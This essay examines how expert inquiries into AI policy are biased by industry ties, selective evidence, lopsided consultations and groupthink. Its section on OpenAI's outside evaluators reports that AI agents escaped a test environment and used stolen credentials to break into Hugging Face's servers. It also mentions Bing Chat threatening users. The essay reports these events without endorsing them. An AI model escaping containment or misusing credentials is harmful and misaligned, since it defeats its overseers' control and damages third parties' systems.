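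Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and automatic facial recognition. Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, then instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry members had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed in.

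The April 2019 guidelines described "critical concerns" and contained no red lines. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, also said that industry had the term "red lines" removed, and singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl said that the group's work was balanced. *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2019) reports that Microsoft had publicly praised the choice of "concerns" over "red lines".

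*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives the fullest defence. She argues that companies belonged in the group because the guidelines relied on them to comply voluntarily. The group adopted the text by consensus, so no faction could impose its view. Any member could have written a dissent, but all of them signed. Disagreements on the most controversial points often did not divide industry from everyone else. The final text also kept a limit of sorts by telling developers not to proceed with a system where no ethically acceptable trade-off existed.

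Smuha is right that consensus stops a majority from imposing its view, but it also gives a veto to anyone willing to walk out. Metzinger says industry won this way. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, also threatened to withdraw if the guidelines kept a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control, and the section was reduced to a footnote.

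Academics may have commercial ties too. EUobserver found that at least nine of the members from academia and civil society belonged to institutions with funding links to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both men said the funding had not affected their advice. Mohamed Abdalla, who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that money doesn't necessarily change anyone's view, but that critics of the industry are less likely to apply for it. Funded academics can therefore lean towards industry as a group even if each of them is sincere.

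Metzinger and Pachl's accounts agree, and they are good evidence that industry members changed the wording of the guidelines, but it is less clear that those members changed the policy. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals and further work to define red lines, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, classifies social scoring as "unacceptable". Metzinger's charge of "ethics-washing" includes using ethical debate to delay regulation. The Act did come five years after the recommendations, but nobody can say how much sooner a ban would have come if the guidelines had contained red lines. In an op-ed excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of, but also the best in the world.

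### Eric Schmidt's commission

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Its 15 members included Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. They chose Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chair. In its final report of March 2021, the commission urged much higher government spending on AI.

WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) makes the conflict of interest plain. The large technology firms with members in the group were competing for Pentagon contracts, such as a $10 billion cloud computing project. Schmidt sat on the board of Google's parent company until 2019 and later invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor. When WIRED asked the companies whether their involvement created conflicts, they mostly ignored the question.

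Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry and that lawmakers and government agencies had appointed them. He said the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics, as well as allied governments, and had support from both parties. He took Congress's action on its recommendations as a sign that the commission had done its job.

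Bajraktari's point about the majority is partly right, although a chair's influence over the agenda goes beyond one vote in fifteen. His point about Congress is weaker, because legislators can adopt a badly grounded recommendation. Many security officials with no shares in technology companies also wanted the government to spend more on AI, so the recommendation alone doesn't show capture. Drafts would be better evidence if they showed whether members with a stake in cloud contracts pushed for different text from members without one.

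### Disclosure, recusal, caps and witnesses

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. In January 2002 the FDA told members at meetings on specific drugs to disclose the type and value of each tie, and nearly all of them did. Lurie and colleagues found that this had little effect on how many members had conflicts or recused themselves. Because the rules did not require members to name competitors, they stopped doing so, and the share of ties with a named competitor fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent. Disclosure did make studies like Lurie's possible. But the European Commission refused EUobserver's request for the declarations of the EU expert group's members, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders couldn't check whether anyone had declared a conflict.

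Recusal, in which a member with a conflict of interest stands aside, goes further but can remove someone the committee needs. One FDA committee considered the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. The agency therefore grants waivers when its need for a member outweighs the conflict, a test set out in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. A list of substitutes makes it easier to replace a recused member. The European Commission (2025) keeps such a list for the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act, and can dismiss experts who no longer meet its independence requirements.

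Pham-Kanter's results suggest being strictest with members who sit on the advisory board of one affected company and have no ties to its rivals. But recusal suits decisions about a single product. An employee of an AI developer has a stake in nearly every question that a general inquiry into AI will consider, so they would have to miss most of it.

A sponsor can instead limit the share of conflicted members. This seems feasible, since 7 of the 16 drug committees kept their rate of conflicts at or below 20 per cent. But it is hard to decide whom to count. EUobserver counted 56 members in the EU group, of whom 26, or 46 per cent, were business representatives. Adding the nine or more people from institutions with technology funding brings the share to at least 62 per cent. A cap also works better where members vote, because in a group that needs consensus, one member may be able to sway the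 outcome by threatening to leave.

The last option is to hear companies as witnesses without appointing their staff as members. The inquiry still gets the companies' knowledge, but their staff do not draft the findings or vote on them. The EU tried something close to this for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. Thirteen appointed experts drafted the code, and about 1,000 participants could comment. Euronews (2025) reported an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that the companies the code would regulate still had an advantage because they were invited to separate workshops with the chairs.

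Witnesses also have conflicts of interest. At the FDA's public hearings, 37 per cent of speakers disclosed one, a higher rate than among committee members, and patient groups that spoke had often taken money from an affected company. Inquiries that hear from industry should publish whom they met and what they received, and give critics the same access to the drafters. The US government's 2026 framework for advanced AI does not meet this standard. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public has "no visibility" into which firms are shaping it.

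### When the experts work for the companies

All these remedies face the objection that the people who know the most advanced AI best work for its developers, or used to. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s, with few credible leaders outside the industry. Another recalled asking a group of researchers at a conference on AI ethics, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and a large share had.

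Excluding everyone with such a past would reduce the influence of money but could make the inquiry rely more on information from companies. In the earlier example, the engineer read the twelve published safety tests and didn't know about the other eight. A former employee of the developer might have noticed that they were missing.

Knowing how a model works doesn't make someone an authority on how much risk the public should accept or who should pay for testing. An inquiry can consult insiders on technical questions and leave the recommendations to members without a stake. It can require former employees who join as members to sell their shares, although this won't change their outlook. It can also check what insiders tell it with people who have tested models for a rival company or a government.

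Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among drug advisers with ties to several competing companies, so sponsors of an AI inquiry might appoint people with ties to several competing developers. This could work if the inquiry is comparing one company's model with another's, because the members' interests pull in different directions. It offers much less protection when the question is whether all developers should face mandatory tests. The companies may then want the same answer, and each tie gives a member another reason to prefer it.

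### Shared funders and schools of thought

Conflict rules mostly cover money from companies, but other ties can give a member a stake. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* notes, in a discussion of medical panels, that scientists who have built their careers on a theory tend to resist evidence that their field has found nothing. Groups outside the AI industry also have reasons to influence AI rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, universities and healthcare among the groups whose income AI may threaten.

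The EU group's dispute over long-term risks involved ties of this kind. One member, Jaan Tallinn, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and two of the centre's researchers advised the group (CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*). People whose institution studies threats to human survival have a professional stake in official reports taking those threats seriously, while experts who have publicly dismissed such threats have a stake in the opposite conclusion. A disclosure form that covers shares and consulting fees would not reveal either stake.

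A shared funder can have a similar effect. Suppose one charitable foundation pays for the research of five of an inquiry's twelve members. The foundation may never have asked them for anything, but it probably chose all five partly because it found their approach convincing. The inquiry's sponsor should publish details of members' research funding from charities as well as companies, so that readers can see such links.

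Recusal is a poor way to deal with members' prior beliefs, because it would remove most of the people who have thought hard about the subject. A sponsor can instead appoint members from more than one school of thought and ask each to name the evidence that would change their mind. This requires the sponsor to know which schools exist, and a minister new to AI may rely on the first experts they meet for that information.

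## How the evidence before an inquiry becomes one-sided

Even inquiry members with no stake in the outcome can judge only the evidence that reaches them. Developers choose which test results to release, and funders choose which studies get done. Companies, campaigners and members of the public decide whether to make a submission. The inquiry decides how much proof it wants before it recommends anything. Any of these choices can leave its members with a selection of evidence that misrepresents the whole, even if every item is true.

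### Three studies out of ten

Suppose an AI system causes some harm, and ten teams separately study whether it does. Each study has a 70 per cent chance of detecting the harm if it is real, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting it if it is not. Seven teams find the harm and three do not, which is the most likely split. The company that sells the system sends the three null results to an official panel, whose members initially thought the harm was as likely as not.

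The chance of a null result is 30 per cent if the harm is real and 95 per cent if it isn't, so each null result multiplies the odds of harm by 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32. Three of them multiply the odds by about 0.03, which lowers the panel's probability of harm from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. If the panel had seen all ten studies, each positive result would have multiplied the odds by 14 (0.70 ÷ 0.05), and the final odds would have been over three million to one in favour of harm. Real studies share methods and data, so neither figure would be so extreme in practice. Every team in the example did honest work and the panel calculated correctly, but it wrongly treated the three studies as a fair sample.

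In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built computer models of this process. Simulated scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time. They share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Simulated policymakers run no experiments and start out doubting the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on only the results that happened to favour the old treatment.

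In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly settled on the new treatment while the policymakers became nearly certain that the old one was better. The policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists directly. Adding scientists to the field generally did not help if policymakers still heard from the same number, because the extra studies gave the propagandist more stray results to pass on.

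Large studies protected the policymakers, since small ones often give the wrong result by chance. If the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of studies with ten patients will record fewer than five successes, but fewer than one in 1,000 studies with 1,000 patients will record fewer than 500. In a second model, the propagandist ran its own studies and published only the favourable ones. Its best plan was always to split its patients into the smallest studies it could. An inquiry should ask why a sponsor has submitted many small studies and no large one.

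The policymakers in these models are rational in a limited sense, because they never suspect that the propagandist is selecting which studies to share. They could also count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but still some.

The models imitate a real campaign, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway reconstructed from documents that emerged in lawsuits. In December 1953, after a study found that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to counter such findings with research of their own. Their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable studies and questioned the others. The industry also paid for research and published only the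 results that suited it, although its own scientists had already linked smoking to disease.

The documents are strong evidence of what the companies intended. It is harder to say how much the campaign delayed regulation, because smoking was an ingrained habit even among doctors and legislators, and the industry also made large political donations. According to the models, selective sharing alone could have misled policymakers.

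### When silence is bad news

A panel that suspects selection can treat silence as a bad sign. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the reasoning in 1981. Suppose every developer has tested its model and has a safety score between 0 and 100, which it can publish or withhold but not falsify. If a regulator assumed that silent developers averaged 50, every developer above 50 would publish. The regulator would then realise that the silent ones all scored below 50 and averaged about 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has no reason to publish. The regulator doesn't need to require disclosure, as long as it assumes the worst of any developer that stays silent.

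The argument fails when the regulator doesn't know whether a developer has a score. Ronald Dye, who studied corporate disclosure, worked out this case in 1985. Suppose only half of developers have run the test, and the others cannot prove that they haven't. The regulator cannot assume the worst about a silent developer, because it may have nothing to report. If scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, developers that scored below about 41 can stay silent, and the regulator will treat them as if they had scored about 41. When a share p of developers have run the test, the cut-off is 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p. Even when 90 per cent have run it, those that scored below about 24 can stay silent.

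The panel in the earlier example has the same problem. If its members knew that ten studies existed and that the company forwards every null result, they could infer that the other seven studies had found the harm. Suppose instead that they know the company's habits but think it equally likely that three or ten studies exist. If the harm were real, three null results out of three would be surprising, while three out of ten would be normal. The panel's probability of harm is then about 26 per cent (0.147 ÷ 0.576). Being suspicious of the company has raised the panel's estimate a good deal, but it still thinks the harm unlikely.

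Developers may also keep quiet for good reasons, such as protecting users' privacy or not teaching attackers how to misuse a model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example where outsiders cannot tell why a developer kept quiet. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it, so nobody outside the company knows whether its engineers found the cause or whether the cause was embarrassing.

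An inquiry that knows which tests exist can again draw conclusions from what developers leave out. It could ask each developer for a dated list of every safety test run on a model, including those the developer won't describe further. This is partly why medical researchers register trials before starting them. But a developer that has to list its tests may prefer not to run them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. A government can reduce the temptation to skip tests by requiring particular ones as well as the list.

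### OpenAI and its outside evaluators

Outside evaluators who talk to a developer's staff can also learn which records exist. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely staff can talk to such evaluators.

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

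OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The company also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not give the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

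Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says she had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. It also says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

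The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the accounts may conflict less than they seem. The three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. Korbak could have broken a rule as the company understood it while sincerely believing he was doing his job. An independent reviewer with access to the messages and the policies in force at the time could probably find out.

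OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information, some of which could help attackers. But even if the dismissals were fully justified, employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may tell evaluators less than the rules permit. An inquiry that relies on the evaluators' next report would then have less evidence and no way of knowing that any was missing.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to restrict outside auditors. But on 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards. The fear of restrictions has more support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces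 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes many of the pilot's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

One of the four, the evaluator Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

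That right to report a refusal partly addresses the weakness in Grossman and Milgrom's argument, because readers will know that OpenAI had something to confirm and chose not to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights of this kind "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot. An inquiry that uses such a report should read the list of what the evaluators could not assess before it reads the findings.

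### Which studies anyone pays for

Even with full disclosure, an inquiry can read only the studies that somebody funded. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, which found that 88 per cent of AI faculty and 97 per cent of ethics faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. These shares include people who received a small grant ten years ago as well as those whose laboratory's whole budget came from industry, so they are less damning than they sound. Still, they suggest that an inquiry will struggle to find academic research with no industry connection.

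A funder can bias a whole field, as it can a panel, by supporting people whose approach it already likes. Suppose ten laboratories use a method that detects a certain harm in seven studies out of ten, and ten others use a method that detects it in three out of ten. If each laboratory runs one study a year, half of the 20 studies will find the harm. A company then gives grants to the second group because it sincerely prefers their method, and each of those laboratories now runs three studies a year. Now only 16 of the 40 studies (7 + 9), or 40 per cent, find the harm. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, who modelled a process like this, called it "industrial selection". A register of tests would not correct the bias, because nobody has hidden any results. Counting studies would mislead the panel, so it would have to compare the methods themselves.

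Some questions also get little study because they are hard to measure. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, while subtler biases in its associations remain. They also cite a review that found that many tests meant to measure the harmlessness of AI systems mostly measured their capability. A panel that relies on the available scores could conclude that a model is safe when the scores mostly reflect how capable it is.

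Industry money doesn't always favour reassuring results. Hiscott acknowledges that some AI company leaders stress the risks of their own technology, and mentions the cynical explanation that they want regulators to see them as the only people who can manage it. An inquiry therefore can't correct for funding by assuming the truth is worse than the literature suggests. It can instead list the studies it would expect to find if a harm were real, see which ones nobody has done, and pay for the most important if it has time.

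### Who answers a call for comments

Most inquiries invite written submissions, partly to hear from people whom funders and developers overlook. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such invitations on AI: a 2023 Australian discussion paper, a 2024 American request for comments on models whose parameters anyone can download, and a 2024 Colombian consultation on a national roadmap. The table groups their counts of respondents.

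| Respondents | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
| Companies and business associations | 136 (30%) | 39 (12%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities, research groups and think tanks | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profit and civil society groups | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
| Government bodies | 5 (1%) | 0 | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 14 (3%) | 4 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
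| Total | 447 | 326 | 73 |

The Australian figures leave out 63 confidential submissions. The Colombian form asked people which sector they worked in, so some people recorded as academics there might have been counted as individuals in the other two countries.

Individuals were the largest group of respondents in both Australia and the United States, but among organisations, businesses and their associations outnumbered non-profit groups by about two to one. Organisations tend to have staff who can answer long technical questions, and the American request contained 52 sub-questions under nine headings. Most respondents answered only a few.

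Who is missing from a consultation matters more than how many people take part. If an algorithm sets a warehouse worker's shifts, she may know something about it that no developer or professor does, but she is unlikely to read a government website that invites comments. Aaronson and Moreno object that less than 1 per cent of each country's population took part. This is a poor test, since hardly any consultation could pass it and an inquiry doesn't need a million submissions to learn what people know.

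The three governments also differed in what they did with the replies. Colombia's ministry accepted comments for nine days and published the final roadmap six days later, with the same structure and content as the draft. It told the researchers that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used them. The American agency's report mentioned the consultation but did not explain how the comments influenced it. Australia allowed about nine weeks, held 12 meetings with 549 participants and published a response that linked its plans to particular submissions. For example, it created a temporary expert group after respondents asked for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments was responsive, which seems too harsh on Australia.

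Inquiries sometimes try to correct lopsided submissions by giving each side equal time at hearings, but this can create a new distortion. Weatherall and colleagues modelled a journalist who always reports one result for each side, and found that this made policymakers slower to accept the truth. In the ten-study example, a panel that heard from one team that found the harm and one that didn't would put the probability of harm at about 82 per cent, which is far better than 3 per cent but still badly understates what the ten studies show. Equal time suits disputes about values, but on factual questions the members need to know how much evidence each witness represents.

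An inquiry can avoid some of these problems by following up submissions as leads instead of counting them as votes. It can also publish a table like the one above for its own submissions and invite submissions from groups that have not replied.

### How much proof to require

An inquiry's standard of proof determines which harms it will act on. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues made a more careful version of this argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argues that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

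Their strongest point is about marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of older technology. If a chatbot gives an attacker only what a search engine would, restricting the chatbot imposes burdens without preventing any harm. Governments that act before they know the marginal risk may restrict useful products while leaving the real danger in place.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from collecting what they would need to meet it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, such as a duty to report incidents, which govern how developers do it. They argue that thin evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner.

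Suppose the panel that saw only three of the ten studies puts the probability of harm at 3 per cent. The harm would cost society 100 units, and a ban costing 40 would prevent it. The ban would prevent 3 units of harm on average, so the panel should reject it. Now suppose a reporting rule costing 1 unit would bring the other seven studies to light in time to act. If the harm is real, society would then adopt the ban and gain 60 units. The rule is therefore worth 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 units on average, which is more than it costs, so even a panel badly misled by selective evidence should want it.

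The absence of past harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. A vehicle with a 4 per cent chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine flights without one about 69 per cent of the time (0.96⁹).

The article's critics make a weaker argument when they compare calls for more evidence about AI with similar statements about tobacco and fossil fuels, because people also ask for more evidence when they don't have enough, not only when they want to delay regulation. The critics also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to technology companies that it did not disclose. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't show that the argument about marginal risk is wrong.

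The two groups agree on more than their articles' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues call evidence "indispensable", and Bommasani's group has since urged governments to encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Several of these measures overlap with Casper and colleagues' 15 proposed process rules, which include registering advanced models and protecting whistleblowers.

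The remaining dispute is mostly about how much process rules cost. Casper and colleagues think many would be nearly trivial for large developers, which have already promised to do similar things. That is plausible for registering a model, but less so for paying an outside body to assess each one. In the example above, the reporting rule stops being worthwhile if it costs more than 1.8 units. An inquiry should therefore state a standard of proof for each measure, since a single standard will be too high for some and too low for others.

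### Invented references

Readers usually assume that the evidence an official report cites at least exists. Two government reports published in 2025 cited works that did not.

In May 2025 a US presidential commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health, known as the MAHA ("Make America Healthy Again") report. The news site NOTUS checked its references and found at least seven that did not appear to exist. One was a paper on teenage anxiety, and the epidemiologist named as its lead author, Katherine Keyes, said she had not written it. Reporters at the *Washington Post* then found that some of the web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the references.

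Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He also found other false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that the firm had used an OpenAI model, and it refunded part of its fee.

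Both governments said the corrections did not affect the substance of the reports. That may be true, since the remaining references may have been enough to support the conclusions. But if some of a report's sources turn out not to exist and its conclusions stay the same, readers may reasonably wonder whether the drafters added the sources after reaching the conclusions.

Checking that a reference exists takes a few minutes, and software can do much of it by matching titles, authors and identification numbers against library databases. Checking only a random sample is less reliable. Deloitte's first version listed 141 references, and 14 of them were missing from the second. If all 14 were invented, a check of 20 random references would have caught at least one about 90 per cent of the time. With seven invented references among the MAHA report's 522 footnotes, the same check would have caught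 one only about a quarter of the time. The secretariat should check every reference and have someone compare each quotation with the original.

Checking that a real source supports the claim attached to it is harder than checking that the source exists. NOTUS also found that the MAHA report misdescribed some genuine studies, which no database search would have revealed. The secretariat can ask the researchers who wrote the most important studies whether the draft describes their work correctly. But this would not show whether the report left out other studies that its writers had read.

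## How a group of experts can agree and still be wrong

An inquiry with impartial members and a fair selection of evidence still has to combine its members' judgments into one. Readers usually find agreement reassuring, and they should if the members reached the same view independently. Agreement means much less if the members learned from the same sources, followed the chair or softened the text until everyone could sign it.

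### Majorities and shared mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting groups in 1785. Suppose a panel of nine answers a yes-or-no question, and each member has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 73 per cent of the time. With 101 such members, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each member has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of nine will be right about 27 per cent of the time, and adding members lowers that chance further.

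Treating agreement among experts as evidence that they are right depends on their judgments being independent, and often they aren't. People who trained together, read the same papers or worked for the same companies tend to make the same mistakes, which is called correlated error. Intelligence agencies in several countries wrongly agreed that Iraq possessed banned weapons, partly because they relied on some of the same sources.

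When a panel averages numerical estimates, correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding members. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average of n members' estimates is then only as accurate as the average from n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent members. Forty members whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones (40 ÷ 12.7), and adding more members at that correlation can never raise the figure above 3.3. Nine members whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to five. The formula is only a rough guide for votes, and an inquiry can seldom measure r, but it suggests that sponsors gain more from choosing members who would make different mistakes than from adding members.

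Members can also share a mistake because they all rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is true of many expert panels. Suppose the evidence points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and each member interprets it correctly 80 per cent of the time. A single member will be right 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A very large panel will almost always interpret the evidence correctly, so its accuracy will approach 70 per cent but cannot exceed it. In the other 30 per cent of cases, the evidence is misleading, and about four-fifths of the members will back the wrong answer.

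Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore replaced Condorcet's conclusion with the more modest claim that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". They argued in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that independence and competence are in tension. This seems plausible for scientific panels, whose members become competent partly by studying the same research.

### What discussion leaves out

Group members who know different things can still fail to share what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones. B and C each had four good and four bad.

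Some groups received the complete profiles, and 83 per cent of them chose A. In the other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members read the same two. Together the members still had all the information, and the researchers had warned them that their descriptions might be incomplete. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this problem a hidden profile, because no member can identify the best answer from their own information.

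Groups are more likely to discuss widely known facts, partly because more people can bring them up. If each member of a four-person group has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. In 52 of the 56 groups, the group chose an option that had been its favourite or joint favourite before the discussion.

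Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, but the groups they designed to start out divided between B and C chose A no more often than the rest. Seven groups with split information chose A, and each happened to have at least two members who preferred A from the start. A panel may therefore gain little from disagreement if nobody in it holds the right view.

The researchers designed the profiles to mislead, and the students had no stake in the result, so 18 per cent is not an estimate of how often real inquiries succeed. But later work supports the explanation. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) gave groups of three a choice between two professors. The quality of the groups' decisions depended only on how much they discussed information that just one member had.

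Status affects who shares information that the rest of the group lacks. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, group members may rate each other as more capable when they mention things the whole group already knows. Leaders and recognised experts don't need to impress anyone, so they talk more about what only they know. A junior member who has noticed a flaw in a safety test has more to lose by raising it.

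Members may also defer to the chair. In Condorcet's example, suppose the chair speaks first and two of the other eight members always vote with the chair. The majority is then right about 67 per cent of the time instead of 73. If four members follow the chair, those five votes are a majority, so the panel is right only as often as the chair, 60 per cent of the time. A chair can avoid this simply by speaking last.

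A rule that everyone must sign the report can hide any remaining disagreement. Suppose six of nine members put the chance of a serious AI accident within five years at 5 per cent, and the other three put it at 50 per cent. All nine could sign a sentence saying that an accident "cannot be ruled out", but a minister who read it would not learn that a third of the panel thinks an accident is as likely as not. Governments follow a similar process when they approve the summaries of UN climate assessments line by line.

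### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

The British government's 2019 risk assessment included two main scenarios for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people and a new disease that killed 200. In her *Module 1 report* (2024), Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examined how officials had arrived at these scenarios.

Officials based the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread much less easily than Covid-19. In 2013, an expert committee had told the health department that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department used SARS as its only model anyway. That left the country with no scenario for a pandemic of any disease other than influenza.

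Experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. But she criticises officials for planning only for influenza, even though SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made another kind of pandemic foreseeable. She found that officials had also wrongly agreed that the country was well prepared, and had collectively failed to consider in advance how well measures such as lockdowns would work.

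Many witnesses blamed groupthink, including the former prime minister David Cameron and the chief medical officer for England, Chris Whitty. Hallett defines it as a tendency for people in a group "to think about the same things in the same way", and concluded that it was partly responsible. Jenny Harries, who ran the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health, rejected that explanation. Hallett herself warns that the word is "simply a description of an outcome", and she is right to do so, because anyone who knows that a consensus was wrong can call it groupthink.

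Evidence from two of its advisers suggests that the government had not asked its experts the right questions. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the advisory group for new respiratory viruses, said that ministers and officials filled the group's agendas with tasks and left no time to consider the unexpected. She had assumed, without knowing, that other groups were doing so. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the vaccination committee, said that as far as he knew the health department had never asked it to plan for any pandemic except influenza. The committees had different members but overlooked the same possibility because officials controlled what they discussed.

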